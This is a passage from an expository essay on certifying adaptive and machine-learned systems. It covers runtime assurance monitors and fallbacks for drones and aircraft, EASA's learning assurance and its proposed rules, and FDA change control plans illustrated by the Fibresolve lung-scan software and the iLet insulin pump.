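The standard separates the unverified "complex function" from four components that developers must assure: an input manager that checks sensor data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions. It also requires two boundaries. In the drone example, the inner boundary is the 60 m line where the monitor triggers a recovery, and the outer one is the edge of the permitted airspace. If the drone crosses the outer boundary, the whole runtime assurance system has failed.

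Designers must work out the conditions in which the protection applies, which the standard calls its coverage. These are the conditions in which at least one monitor and at least one recovery function work. If the fallback can handle winds up to 15 m/s and the monitor works only in daylight, the coverage is daylight with winds up to 15 m/s. Designers must ensure that the system operates only within this coverage. Conditions that nobody foresaw are therefore acceptable only if the monitor and the fallback still work in them as analysed.

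Designers also have to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery, and prevent dangerous jolts when control switches. The standard advises them to set an acceptable false-alarm rate, avoid frequent switching, and not use runtime assurance to make up for a poor complex function. It is meant to let developers who follow it upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval.

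ASTM lists F3269-21 as active, but it is a voluntary standard and does not bind any regulator. According to its text, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with such functions when ASTM wrote the standard. An aviation authority must decide separately whether to accept compliance with an ASTM standard as evidence. The FAA does so cautiously in *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), a list for small aeroplanes effective 18 November 2026. The agency requires changes to some of the standards it accepts and intends the list for traditional aeroplanes, not novel designs.

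### Leaving the protected envelope

Rushby finds Simplex attractive for an undamaged aircraft. Gain scheduling can require as many as 30 sets of gains, and engineers have to certify each set and make the transitions between them smooth. If an adaptive controller did the ordinary flying, the conventional controllers would only have to be safe, not perform well, so engineers would need far fewer sets.

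The monitor could track a Lyapunov function, the kind of quantity used earlier to prove that an adaptive controller is stable. Suppose the fallback can only reduce this quantity, and every state where the quantity is below 1 is admissible. Then all those states are recoverable, and the monitor needs to check only one number.

Damage undermines this argument, because a fallback designed for an intact aircraft may be unable to fly a damaged one. The only remaining option may be to remove the protection and let the adaptive controller try to fly the aircraft, which requires an automatic or manual switch. Rushby considers an automatic switch impossible to certify and doubts that pilots would ever use a manual one. He also thinks it almost impossible to state useful assumptions about damage, since any part of any control surface might come off, or stay on and flap.

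He was more hopeful in his 2009 work on safety cases, which argued that monitors could provide a potentially certifiable way into an adaptive mode. As in the earlier comparison of damaged and healthy aircraft, the danger is that wrong switching does more harm than adaptation prevents. Rushby's presentation of that work puts an upper limit on this risk. Let *f* be the fraction of flights that need the adaptive mode, *c* the cost of entering it wrongly, and *p* the probability that the monitor has a flaw that would ever make it do so. The risk from wrong switching is at most

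(1 − *f*) × *c* × *p*

Since 1 − *f* is close to 1 and *c* is presumably large, Rushby concluded that *p* must be very small. The bound is pessimistic because a flawed monitor would not fail on every flight, but it could cause harm on almost any of them.

A real emergency can also look like a fault. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a violent upset. The aircraft's fault detection treated a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset the flight displays. The designers had in effect assumed that the aircraft would not roll that fast, but it did, and the pilots lost their displays while they needed them to recover.

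Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, proposes monitoring the assumptions in the safety case. He argues that checking individual requirements is unlikely to help, because a system can meet them while it is in a bad state overall. He cites an Airbus A340 on which two engines ran out of fuel in February 2005. The aircraft gave control to the fuel computer that it rated as healthier, but that computer could not send its commands. The backup never started because the computers had not indicated that both had failed. A monitor that checked whether the computer in charge could send commands would have addressed the problem directly. But engineers can only monitor assumptions that they have identified and can measure with the sensors they have.

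As a compromise, a monitor could keep the adaptive corrections small enough for a conventional controller to guarantee stability, and remove this limit only as a last resort. Engineers would have less to prove about normal flight, but would still need a way to decide when to remove the limit. Rushby also doubts the usual reasons for wanting damage-adaptive control. Proponents cite a DC-10 that lost its hydraulics near Sioux City and a 737 whose rudder jammed near Pittsburgh, but in both cases he would have preferred a better aeroplane to an adaptive controller.

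### Checking the monitor itself

If the safety claim rests on the monitor, it needs strong evidence that the monitor's code is correct. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes work on Copilot, a language NASA uses to write monitors for experimental vehicles such as drones and rovers. An engineer states a condition, for example that the average of the last five temperature readings has fallen below 18°C, and Copilot generates the C code that checks it.

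The CopilotVerifier tool then tries to prove that the generated code gives the same outputs as the engineer's specification for every possible sequence of inputs. It also checks that the code cannot crash except where the specification would. The tool produces a separate proof for each monitor. This took less work than proving the whole compiler correct would have, and the project took just under a year.

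The tool found several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe use of memory. A function that should return the sign of a number returned 1 for zero instead of 0. A monitor that used this function to tell whether a drone was moving towards a boundary could have treated a stationary drone as an approaching one. The developers have fixed these bugs.

Scott and colleagues distinguish verifying a monitor from validating it, where validation means showing that the monitor enforces the property its designers intended. CopilotVerifier addresses only verification. It could prove that the drone's monitor always triggers at 60 m but not that 60 m is enough. Rushby expected the most likely flaw in a formally verified monitor to be that it checks the wrong property because of a mistake in the safety case.

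### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A different kind of monitor checks whether the complex controller's inputs resemble those it was trained or tested on. Rushby's 2008 plans included monitors that warn when a system leaves the scenarios seen in testing. Such a novelty detector could give early warning of distribution shift, but novelty is not a reliable sign of danger. The detector may raise an alarm over a newly painted hangar, which is harmless, and miss a sensor stuck at a normal reading, which may cause a crash.

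Even when the detector is accurate, most of its alarms may be false. Suppose one decision in 10,000 involves a dangerously novel input, and the detector catches 99% of such inputs but raises an alarm on 1% of the rest. In a million decisions, it will catch 99 of the 100 dangerous inputs and raise 9,999 false alarms, or about 101 for each true one. At ten decisions a second, it will raise a false alarm about every ten seconds.

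Whether this false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on the fallback. A drone that slows slightly at each alarm may still be useful, but one that lands each time is not. The same rate would be unacceptable for a switch that put a healthy aircraft into an untested adaptive mode.

Requiring two alarms in a row usually removes fewer false alarms than it would if the detector's errors were independent, because successive camera images are nearly identical and tend to produce the same mistake. With independent errors, it would cut the false alarms to about one for each true one. Waiting for more images also uses up stopping distance. At 20 m/s, the drone travels 10 m in another half-second.

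Statistical calibration can control some of these error rates. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that uses it to warn test pilots of danger during aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose characteristics are only partly known. The monitor is calibrated on simulated flights beforehand, so it doesn't need to run simulations in the air.

The underlying method, conformal prediction, needs few assumptions. Suppose engineers simulate 99 flights that become unsafe and give each a danger score based on its early readings. If they set the alarm to sound at the fifth-lowest score or above, a new unsafe flight from the same population has at most a 5% chance of going undetected. This guarantee does not limit false alarms, which engineers must measure separately on safe flights. It also no longer holds if real flights differ from the simulated ones. Calibration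 therefore helps with uncertainty that engineers can simulate, but it guarantees nothing in the unfamiliar conditions that a novelty detector is supposed to recognise.

### What the fallback needs

The fallback needs a safe state to reach. A drone can hover, but only until its battery runs low. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre such as a climb or a level turn, and a person or a system must eventually land it. ASTM allows a recovery that keeps an aircraft safe without returning it to normal operation. A designer who relies on this must show that the aircraft can stay in that state long enough for someone to resolve the problem. A turn that avoids one boundary may also lead into another aircraft's path.

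The monitor and the fallback also need data on the aircraft's position and surroundings. If they share a camera with the complex controller and the camera misses a cable, all three will miss it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that extra copies of the same learned perception software may share design faults. It extends the architecture from control to perception and lets the learned and safety-assured parts cooperate.

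*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two ways to keep small drones apart when their satellite navigation becomes unreliable. The drones used a learned controller, and both methods relied on the same worst-case estimate of the drones' positions. Overriding commands that looked unsafe on that estimate gave no measurable improvement, but giving the estimate to the controller and letting it respond cut near mid-air collisions by 90%. According to the study, the overrides considered only one step at a time and disrupted the longer avoidance manoeuvres that the controller had learned.

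This result is awkward for a certifier because the more effective protection relied on the complex controller to respond well, while the safety argument for Simplex works because it does not depend on that controller. A developer could use corrected sensor data to improve performance and keep a separate fallback to support the formal safety claim, but would then have to show that the fallback could handle the same poor navigation.

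Finally, Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantee becomes invalid if the real vehicle departs significantly from its model. Guardrails had a mild form of this problem in flight. It never commanded more than the 4 g limit, but the measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because its model of how the aircraft responds to commands was too simple. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better model.

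A margin works well when engineers know roughly how wrong the model could be. For the drone, allowing for braking 10% weaker than expected adds less than 6 m to the 60 m, and most operators could spare that. Allowing for braking half as strong as expected adds 50 m, and no margin would be enough if the braking failed completely.

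## Machine-learned functions in civil aircraft

A fallback can protect an aircraft from a controller that behaves badly, but some machine-learned functions don't control anything. A camera system that detects other aircraft, for instance, only alerts the pilot, so it is useful only if it is usually right. To approve such a system, a regulator has to evaluate the learned model itself.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out in detail how it would certify machine-learned functions. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that breaking requirements down into smaller ones, as engineers do for conventional software, may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour. It asks instead for evidence that the system performs safely and reliably within a declared domain.

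### Evidence about data

EASA developed its method, called learning assurance, in two joint projects with Daedalean, a Zurich company that makes camera-based systems for aircraft. Conventional development follows a V, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and then back up through tests of the code, the equipment and the aircraft. The first project adapted this into a W, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021). The developer specifies the data, trains the model and verifies it in the first half of the W, then installs it on the aircraft's computer and verifies it again in the second.

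The data must be complete, covering the whole declared domain, and representative, reflecting how often each condition occurs in service. The developer must also show that the model generalises, performing about as well on new examples as on those used for training, and that it is robust, so that small disturbances to the input don't cause large errors. The declared domain gives these claims a definite meaning. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog essay on EASA's latest proposals, reports that the agency calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. The essay explains that an engineer who cannot link an output to a rule can at least show that it occurred inside the declared limits.

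### A system that finds the runway

The main European guidance is EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose Issue 02 appeared in March 2024. The paper includes several use cases to check that developers can meet its objectives. One is Daedalean's visual landing guidance, in which a neural network finds the corners of the runway in images from a forward-facing camera. Other software uses the corners to work out where the aircraft is relative to the runway. The numbers in the following walk-through are invented.

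The developer first defines the domain for the whole system, which might be daylight approaches to paved runways from 3 km out, in visibility of at least 5 km. EASA also wants a more detailed domain for the learned part, with these conditions translated into properties of images. If the camera is 2,000 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a runway 45 m wide spans about 29 pixels at 3 km and 86 pixels at 1 km, so the network must handle both sizes. At 3 km, misjudging the width by one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 100 m. The developer can use this to set how accurately the network must locate the runway's corners. Testers can check that requirement even though no single weight in the network corresponds to it.

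Completeness and representativeness can conflict when a developer collects data. Suppose that 2% of approaches are towards a low sun. A representative set of 10,000 images would contain only 200 of these, so the developer includes 2,000 in the set to cover the condition adequately. If the network misplaces the runway in 10% of low-sun images and 1% of the others, its error rate on this set is 2.8%. Weighted by how often each condition occurs in service, the rate is about 1.2%. The second figure better predicts overall performance, but a pilot landing into the sun would still get a wrong answer one time in ten. The developer therefore needs a separate requirement for that condition.

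To check that the network generalises, testers use images of runways that it has not seen, since it might otherwise do well by recognising particular airports. For *n* independent test cases drawn from the conditions of use, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than

*ε* = √(ln 20/(2*n*))

With 15,000 cases, *ε* is one percentage point. But successive frames of a video are almost identical, so if the 15,000 images come from 50 landings, and only the landings are independent of one another, *n* is 50 and *ε* is 17 percentage points. The formula is conservative, and other methods can give a tighter limit, but none can get as much information from 50 landings as from 15,000.

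To check robustness, testers might add noise, blur or a smear on the lens and measure how far the corners move. They then repeat much of the work on the aircraft's computer, which may store the weights less precisely than the training computer.

In flight, the system has to check that it is still inside its domain. Ordinary instruments can confirm the time, the height and the distance to the runway. It is much harder to tell whether an image resembles the training data, and a detector for this has the same weaknesses as the novelty detectors described earlier. If a check fails, the system can withdraw its guidance and leave the pilot to land without it.

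EASA applied its guidelines only partially in these use cases. They show what the evidence might look like, but they are not approvals.

### What Issue 02 leaves out

EASA classifies AI by how the work is divided between the system and a person. At Level 1, AI assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can decide and act under human oversight. At Level 3, it may operate with limited human intervention or none. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper covers Levels 1 and 2, and the agency describes it as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance.

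EASA also limits how critical a learned component can be. At first, it would accept no machine-learned items at software levels A and B, where failures have the worst consequences. It would accept unsupervised learning only at the lowest eligible level. Supervised learning uses training examples labeled with the right answer, such as the true position of the runway. In unsupervised learning, the model looks for patterns in unlabeled examples, so testers have less to compare its output against.

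Level C is therefore the highest level initially open to a learned component. It applies when a failure could reduce the safety margin and increase the pilot's workload, according to Avionics News (2023). On large aeroplanes, such failures must usually occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three used for road deaths, showing this through testing alone would take 300,000 failure-free hours, or about four months of continuous flying by 100 aircraft. For catastrophic failures, the usual limit is one in a billion hours, which Butler and Finelli showed is far too low to verify by testing. Starting at Level C makes sense because experience in service could eventually show whether the developer's claims are correct.

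Issue 02 covers only frozen models, because the method's test results apply to one particular set of weights. A developer may still use images from aircraft in service to train a better network for a later approval. Learning assurance does nothing to solve the problems that kept self-adjusting flight controllers out of civil service.

The limits also rule out some systems that developers wanted to build. In an old roadmap, Daedalean said it planned to upgrade its landing system to Level B in 2024 so that the system could control the aircraft directly in an emergency.

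### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Like Issue 02, it covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to write this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that by September 2026 comments on the first proposal had closed, but EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second.

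Pilots have objected to opaque models. The European Cockpit Association's response to the NPA, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, calls "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Read strictly, this would exclude the runway network, since nobody can follow how it gets from pixels to corners. The association has a practical point, because pilots need to know when to distrust a system. But explaining a system's output does not show how accurate the system is. For example, a display that highlighted the four corners the network had found would help a pilot notice an obvious mistake, but it would not show how often the network makes subtle ones.

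EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. According to its announcement (EASA, 2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and Level 3 operations, in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA took comments until 12 August and still described the document as proposed in September.

Accepting reinforcement learning would not in itself allow an aircraft to learn in service. A developer can train a controller through millions of simulated flights and freeze it before approval. Unlike the runway network, the controller can't be tested with only a fixed set of images, because its own actions determine what it encounters next. The developer also has to show that the simulator responds realistically to actions that no pilot would have taken.

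In the landing example, the pilot takes over when the system leaves its domain, so removing the pilot means finding a replacement for that role. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two in Issue 03. With remote oversight, a person at a distance steps in when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent automated system monitors the first. A remote supervisor can help only if the aircraft detects that it is in trouble, and an automated supervisor needs its own evidence of reliability. If that supervisor were also a neural network trained on similar data, it might miss the same hazards.

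The essay also reports that Issue 03 would give credit for a net safety benefit. Certification normally considers the harm a system could do by failing, but not the accidents it could prevent. Under the proposal, a system shown to make flying safer overall could drop one assurance level, subject to a minimum level and an EASA board's decision. This reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions.

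This is compatible with EASA's statement in September that AI "cannot lower safety expectations" if the benefit is real, though the two seem to conflict. Suppose a traffic detector would prevent ten collisions for every one it caused by distracting a pilot. Delaying it for years to reduce the collisions it causes would lead to more deaths. But the developer has to estimate how many collisions the system will prevent and cause before it enters service, and the credit relaxes scrutiny of the same system whose performance determines the benefit. Evidence of the benefit therefore needs to come from outside the developer's own tests.

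Issue 03 suggests "shadow operations" as one source of real-world data. The system presumably runs on ordinary flights without anyone acting on its output. This would work well for counting the aircraft a traffic detector spots and the false alarms it raises, but it wouldn't show how pilots respond to the alarms. It would also provide less evidence about a system that steers, because the shadow system encounters only the situations that the pilot's decisions lead to. If the system made an error at the start of an approach that would have taken the aircraft off course, the images recorded a minute later would be unaffected.

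According to the essay, Issue 03 allows off-the-shelf models, including large language models, under strict limits on how critical they can be. The applicant may know little about the data used to build such a model. Learning assurance depends on those data, so the case for the model has to rest more on its measured performance in the declared domain.

### The FAA and the industry standard

The FAA's 2024 roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, not a set of objectives for applicants to meet. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting where failure would do less harm, and building on existing aviation rules and industry standards. It also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because the people and organisations that design and operate it must remain responsible for safety. EASA classifies systems mainly by how much authority they have, while the FAA puts more weight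 on whether they have finished learning. The FAA's distinction is more useful for deciding whether the model in use is still the one that was tested.

Both agencies are relying on a joint standard for some of the technical detail. SAE International, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE set up a committee in 2019 to write it. The standard will have two designations, ARP6983 and ED-324, and will cover the development and assurance of aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. The committee released a draft for comment in August 2025, announced in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). A presentation to the FAA that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. It is unclear whether the committee met that target. According to a EUROCAE work programme, a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement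 learning was not due until June 2027.

Even with a common standard, Europe and the United States might have different rules. Warwick observes in *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation* that the two struggle to harmonise aviation regulation because they make rules in very different ways. An applicant might therefore have to satisfy two authorities that interpret the same evidence differently.

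### Waiting for the first certificate

A developer doesn't have to wait for the final rules, because EASA can set special conditions for an individual project. EASA says in an overview of its AI work that it already uses its concept papers to do this. PilotEye, a traffic detector that Daedalean developed with the avionics manufacturer Avidyne, has come closest to certification among publicly known projects. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, it uses cameras to look for hazards such as birds, gliders and parachutes. It supplements existing traffic-avoidance equipment, which limits the harm if it misses a hazard.

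The expected certification date has slipped repeatedly. Daedalean's old roadmap listed 2023 as the date for a Level C certificate. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager said the framework would allow a first Level 1 system to be certified in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). AIN (2025) reported in June that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits of Daedalean's traffic detectors, one for aeroplanes and one for helicopters, and that the company expected certification by the end of the year.

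As of early October 2026, neither agency appears to have announced a certificate for PilotEye. Another product may be certified first. Dubois suggested in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the earliest approvals might be for systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection.

New avionics are often late, so the delay is not strong evidence against learning assurance. In an interview with Scerri at the 2025 Paris Airshow, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur said that certification had been "the big unsolved debate" but that the company had now developed a method with both regulators. The public cannot yet check that claim against a completed approval. Until there is one, nobody outside these projects can see how much data a regulator considers enough or which gaps it will accept.

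### Proving that the domain is complete

One objection to learning assurance is that it replaces the problem of testing the system in every condition with the problem of showing that the declared domain includes every factor that affects performance. Suppose the runway system's domain specifies light, visibility, distance and type of surface, and an airport has a taxiway of similar width and colour beside the runway. Every declared factor is within its limits, so the checks pass, but the network may mistake the taxiway for the runway. The data could be complete by the developer's definition and contain no such airport.

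The objection is weaker when a model has only a few inputs. The fuel-measurement network described earlier reads a limited set of sensors, each with a known physical range. Engineers could define every possible input and use a mathematical bound to cover the gaps between test points. They would still have to show that each sensor reading meant what they thought it meant, but they couldn't overlook an input the way the landing system's developer overlooked taxiways. A camera image contains millions of values, and no list of conditions captures everything that might appear in it.

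Even for images, declaring the domain helps by giving the assessor something specific to challenge and letting the developer exclude conditions instead of claiming to handle them. If snow-covered runways are outside the domain, the developer needs evidence that the system will recognise snow and disengage, which is a narrower task than landing on it. The operator can also refuse to use the system at airports where snow is forecast.

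Test results can also expose missing factors. Suppose the network has an error rate of 1% overall, and testers have 1,000 independent images from each of 20 airports with similar declared conditions. They should see about 10 errors at each airport, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 20. If one airport has 40, a factor the developer has not declared is affecting the network. Engineers can then examine the images, find the taxiway, and either add similar airports to the data or exclude them from the domain.

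This check works only for factors that vary among the test airports. If none of the 20 has a misleading taxiway, the results will look consistent and the developer will have no reason to suspect a gap. Testing at more airports makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. For a Level C system with an attentive pilot, a regulator may reasonably accept the remaining risk, because the pilot can see the runway and ignore the guidance. That reasoning does not apply to a Level 3 aircraft with nobody watching.

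A declared domain is also of little use for a system that must cope with conditions its designers couldn't list. The developer can certify the runway network by keeping it away from unfamiliar conditions, but a controller meant to save an aircraft after unforeseen damage has to keep working in them.

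## Medical devices approved together with their future changes

Under EASA's learning assurance, a regulator evaluates one frozen model, and a developer who trains a better one has to apply again. American medical law instead lets a maker get approval for a device and a set of its future changes at the same time. This is the most developed legal form of bounded adaptation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally judged a device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Makers usually had to file another submission to change a device significantly. That works better for a hip implant than for software that reads scans, which its maker could improve every few months by training it on more scans.

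### What the maker sets out in advance

The alternative is a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts.

In the first part, the maker lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance that the changed device must reach. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify, such as retraining on more scans of the same kind or accepting images from another brand of scanner. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, and whether a person will approve each update or software will make it automatically. The FDA suggests limiting how far automatic updates can change the device.

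The second part is a protocol for how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release each update. The maker has to keep test data separate from training data and set the pass mark beforehand. The maker compares the modified device with both the original version and the most recent one. If the new version fails, the maker records the failure and leaves the change out, unless it can trace the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan and test again.

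In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests control those risks. The manufacturer also has to consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

A maker still needs a new submission to make a significant change that is not in the plan, and usually to alter the plan itself. The device must keep its intended use. The FDA thinks it could rarely judge in advance whether a device would remain safe and effective for a different disease or group of patients. Departing from the plan can make it illegal to sell the device.

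If the maker updates the device by hand, each version is a frozen model, and the plan makes the updates traceable by linking every permitted change to a test method. The plan also sets bounds on the device's average measured performance, so an update can pass with the same overall accuracy and still give some patients a different answer than the previous version would have given.

### The law and its uptake

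The FDA proposed these plans in 2019. Congress gave them a statutory basis on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a maker needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan. The FDA may set performance requirements for such changes and require the maker to notify the agency or users if the device does not work as intended.

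FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. The guidance, which unlike the statute is not binding, replaced the December 2024 version and keeps the same three parts. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan does not give a device blanket permission to learn by itself.

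Few makers have used the option so far. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had a plan (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and could not identify why more makers had not used the option.

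In a later count, up to April 2026, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 170 devices with plans across all fields of medicine, though that total apparently includes devices without AI. In radiology, which accounts for most AI devices, 34 had plans. The FDA cleared 22 of those in 2025 alone, so the number is growing from a very low base.

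### A lung-scan reader and its three permitted changes

Imvaria's Fibresolve software checks CT scans of the lungs for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). IPF scars the lungs and is hard to tell apart from about 200 related diseases, sometimes even with a surgical biopsy. Fibresolve reports either "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive", and specialists weigh this result along with other evidence. The FDA first authorised the software in 2024. It cleared it again on 7 November 2025, this time with a change control plan (FDA, 2025).

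According to its public summary, that plan allows Imvaria to alter the model's architecture, train the model on new data, or add inputs other than images, such as the patient's age, sex and lung function. The scan must remain an input, and the intended use stays the same. For each change, Imvaria must apply the statistical standards of the original authorisation and show that the new version is non-inferior, meaning not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed beforehand.

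The summary's impact assessment is brief. It lists the same risk for all three changes, that the model could perform worse clinically or generalise less well, and the same protection, which is to run the new model on the test data and check the code. The full plan presumably contains more, but doctors and patients cannot see it.

Imvaria has since developed a second version, described in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study whose authors include the company's chief executive. A new neural network analyzes the scan together with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The software combines that network's output with the original model's. If any of the extra information is missing, the software uses only the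 original, approved model.

The researchers ran both versions on the scans of 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. The margin was ten percentage points.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of IPF patients it flagged | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity: share of other patients it did not flag | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

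Version 2 passed comfortably, since the lower ends of the intervals are far above −10. It found three more cases of IPF and raised three fewer false alarms, an improvement that could be due to chance. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the gains as modest and not statistically significant.

Imvaria had used the same 300 patients to test version 1. In its review of that version, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA warned that the results might not hold for modern equipment because the patients' scans dated from 2005 to 2018. The FDA also disagreed with the study's main measures of success because they favoured the device. It concluded that Fibresolve offered a "small probable benefit" and required a further study with modern scans after the device went on sale.

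The test of version 2 shows that the update did not seriously harm performance on the old scans. This is what the plan requires, but it doesn't resolve that doubt, because the plan has the same weakness as the original evidence.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge reusing the patients, and argue that comparing versions on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision. They are right if the question is whether an update made the device worse, because both versions read the same scans and differences between patients cancel out. Imvaria would need new scans with confirmed diagnoses to find out how well either version works today. Running both versions on them would take little effort, but the diagnoses take time. In this group, the median wait from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days.

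### One change for everyone, or a different one for each patient

Fibresolve's plan covers updates to the shared algorithm, which the FDA calls global changes. Local changes differ between devices to suit a particular hospital or patient, and the maker has to explain what conditions justify them.

Local adaptation could correct a weakness, since hospitals use different scanners and treat different people, but it also divides up the evidence. Suppose 500 hospitals each see 20 patients a year with a disease that a device detects 55% of the time. If they all use the same version, a year's use gives 10,000 cases, enough to measure the detection rate to within about one percentage point. If every hospital has its own version, each version has only 20 cases a year and the uncertainty is about 22 points either way, so a local version could become much worse before anyone could tell.

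A maker can partly avoid this problem by testing the rule that produces the local versions instead of testing each version. This requires trying the rule on many patients and letting it adapt to each one.

### An insulin system that learns its user

The iLet, an insulin pump system from the American company Beta Bionics, went through such a test. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. With an ordinary pump, patients and their doctors choose the dosing rates, and patients count the carbohydrates in each meal. To start the iLet, the user enters only their body weight. A glucose sensor then sends a reading every five minutes, and the software calculates how much insulin to deliver.

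The software keeps revising its estimate of how much background insulin the user needs, and it also learns mealtime doses. The user announces breakfast, lunch or dinner and says whether the meal is usual for them, smaller or larger. The software then adjusts its dose for the next such meal based on how much insulin the earlier ones required.

The rules for making these adjustments stay fixed. The user can choose among a few glucose targets but cannot otherwise change the dosing. When glucose falls too low, the software reduces or stops the background insulin. It cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so the last protection is for the user to notice the alarm and eat sugar.

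The Bionic Pancreas Research Group reported the main trial in 2022, in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*. The trial followed 326 people aged 6 to 79 for 13 weeks. Of these, 219 used the iLet and 107 continued their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. The main measure was HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. It fell from 7.9% to 7.3% in the iLet group and stayed at 7.7% in the other. After adjustment, HbA1c was half a percentage point lower with the iLet, a difference large enough to matter medically.

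The evidence on severe low blood sugar, in which a person needs someone else's help, is much weaker. The iLet group had 17.7 such events per 100 participant-years and the comparison group had 10.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. That is about ten events in the iLet group and three in the comparison group over 13 weeks. With so few events, the iLet's true rate could be less than half the usual rate or about nine times as high, so the trial could not establish whether the device increases the risk. The iLet group spent no more time with very low glucose readings than the comparison group, which is reassuring but only indirect evidence.

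The FDA cleared the iLet in May 2023. Unlike most systems in the earlier cases, it had already adapted to its users under the conditions in which people would use it. Trial participants wore it at home, at school and at work, and ate what they normally ate. The trial sampled 219 learning histories from roughly the population that would later use the device, so nobody had to list every possible learned setting or prove a bound for all of them.

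If the learning rule produced dangerous doses in one user in 100, a trial of this size would have an 11% chance of including no such user. Thirteen weeks of data also provide little evidence of what the software would learn over several years, or during a pregnancy or a long illness.

Diabetes also suits this kind of demonstration because many patients are willing to take part, the software adapts within days, and a poor dose usually shows up in the glucose readings while there is still time to act. Demonstrating a flight controller that adapts to a broken wing offers none of these advantages.

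### The European rule

The EU's AI Act also allows for changes agreed in advance. Most AI that needs outside assessment under medical device rules counts as high-risk under the Act. Article 43(4) requires a high-risk system to go through a new conformity assessment whenever its provider makes a "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn after sale, changes to it do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

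The Act gives much less detail than the FDA about what such a record must contain. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely the provider must define the permitted changes. The Act's concept of a substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in the EU's separate law on medical devices, which handles changes mainly through the maker's quality system and the private bodies that assess it. A maker could therefore know that a change is acceptable under one law and still be unsure about the other.

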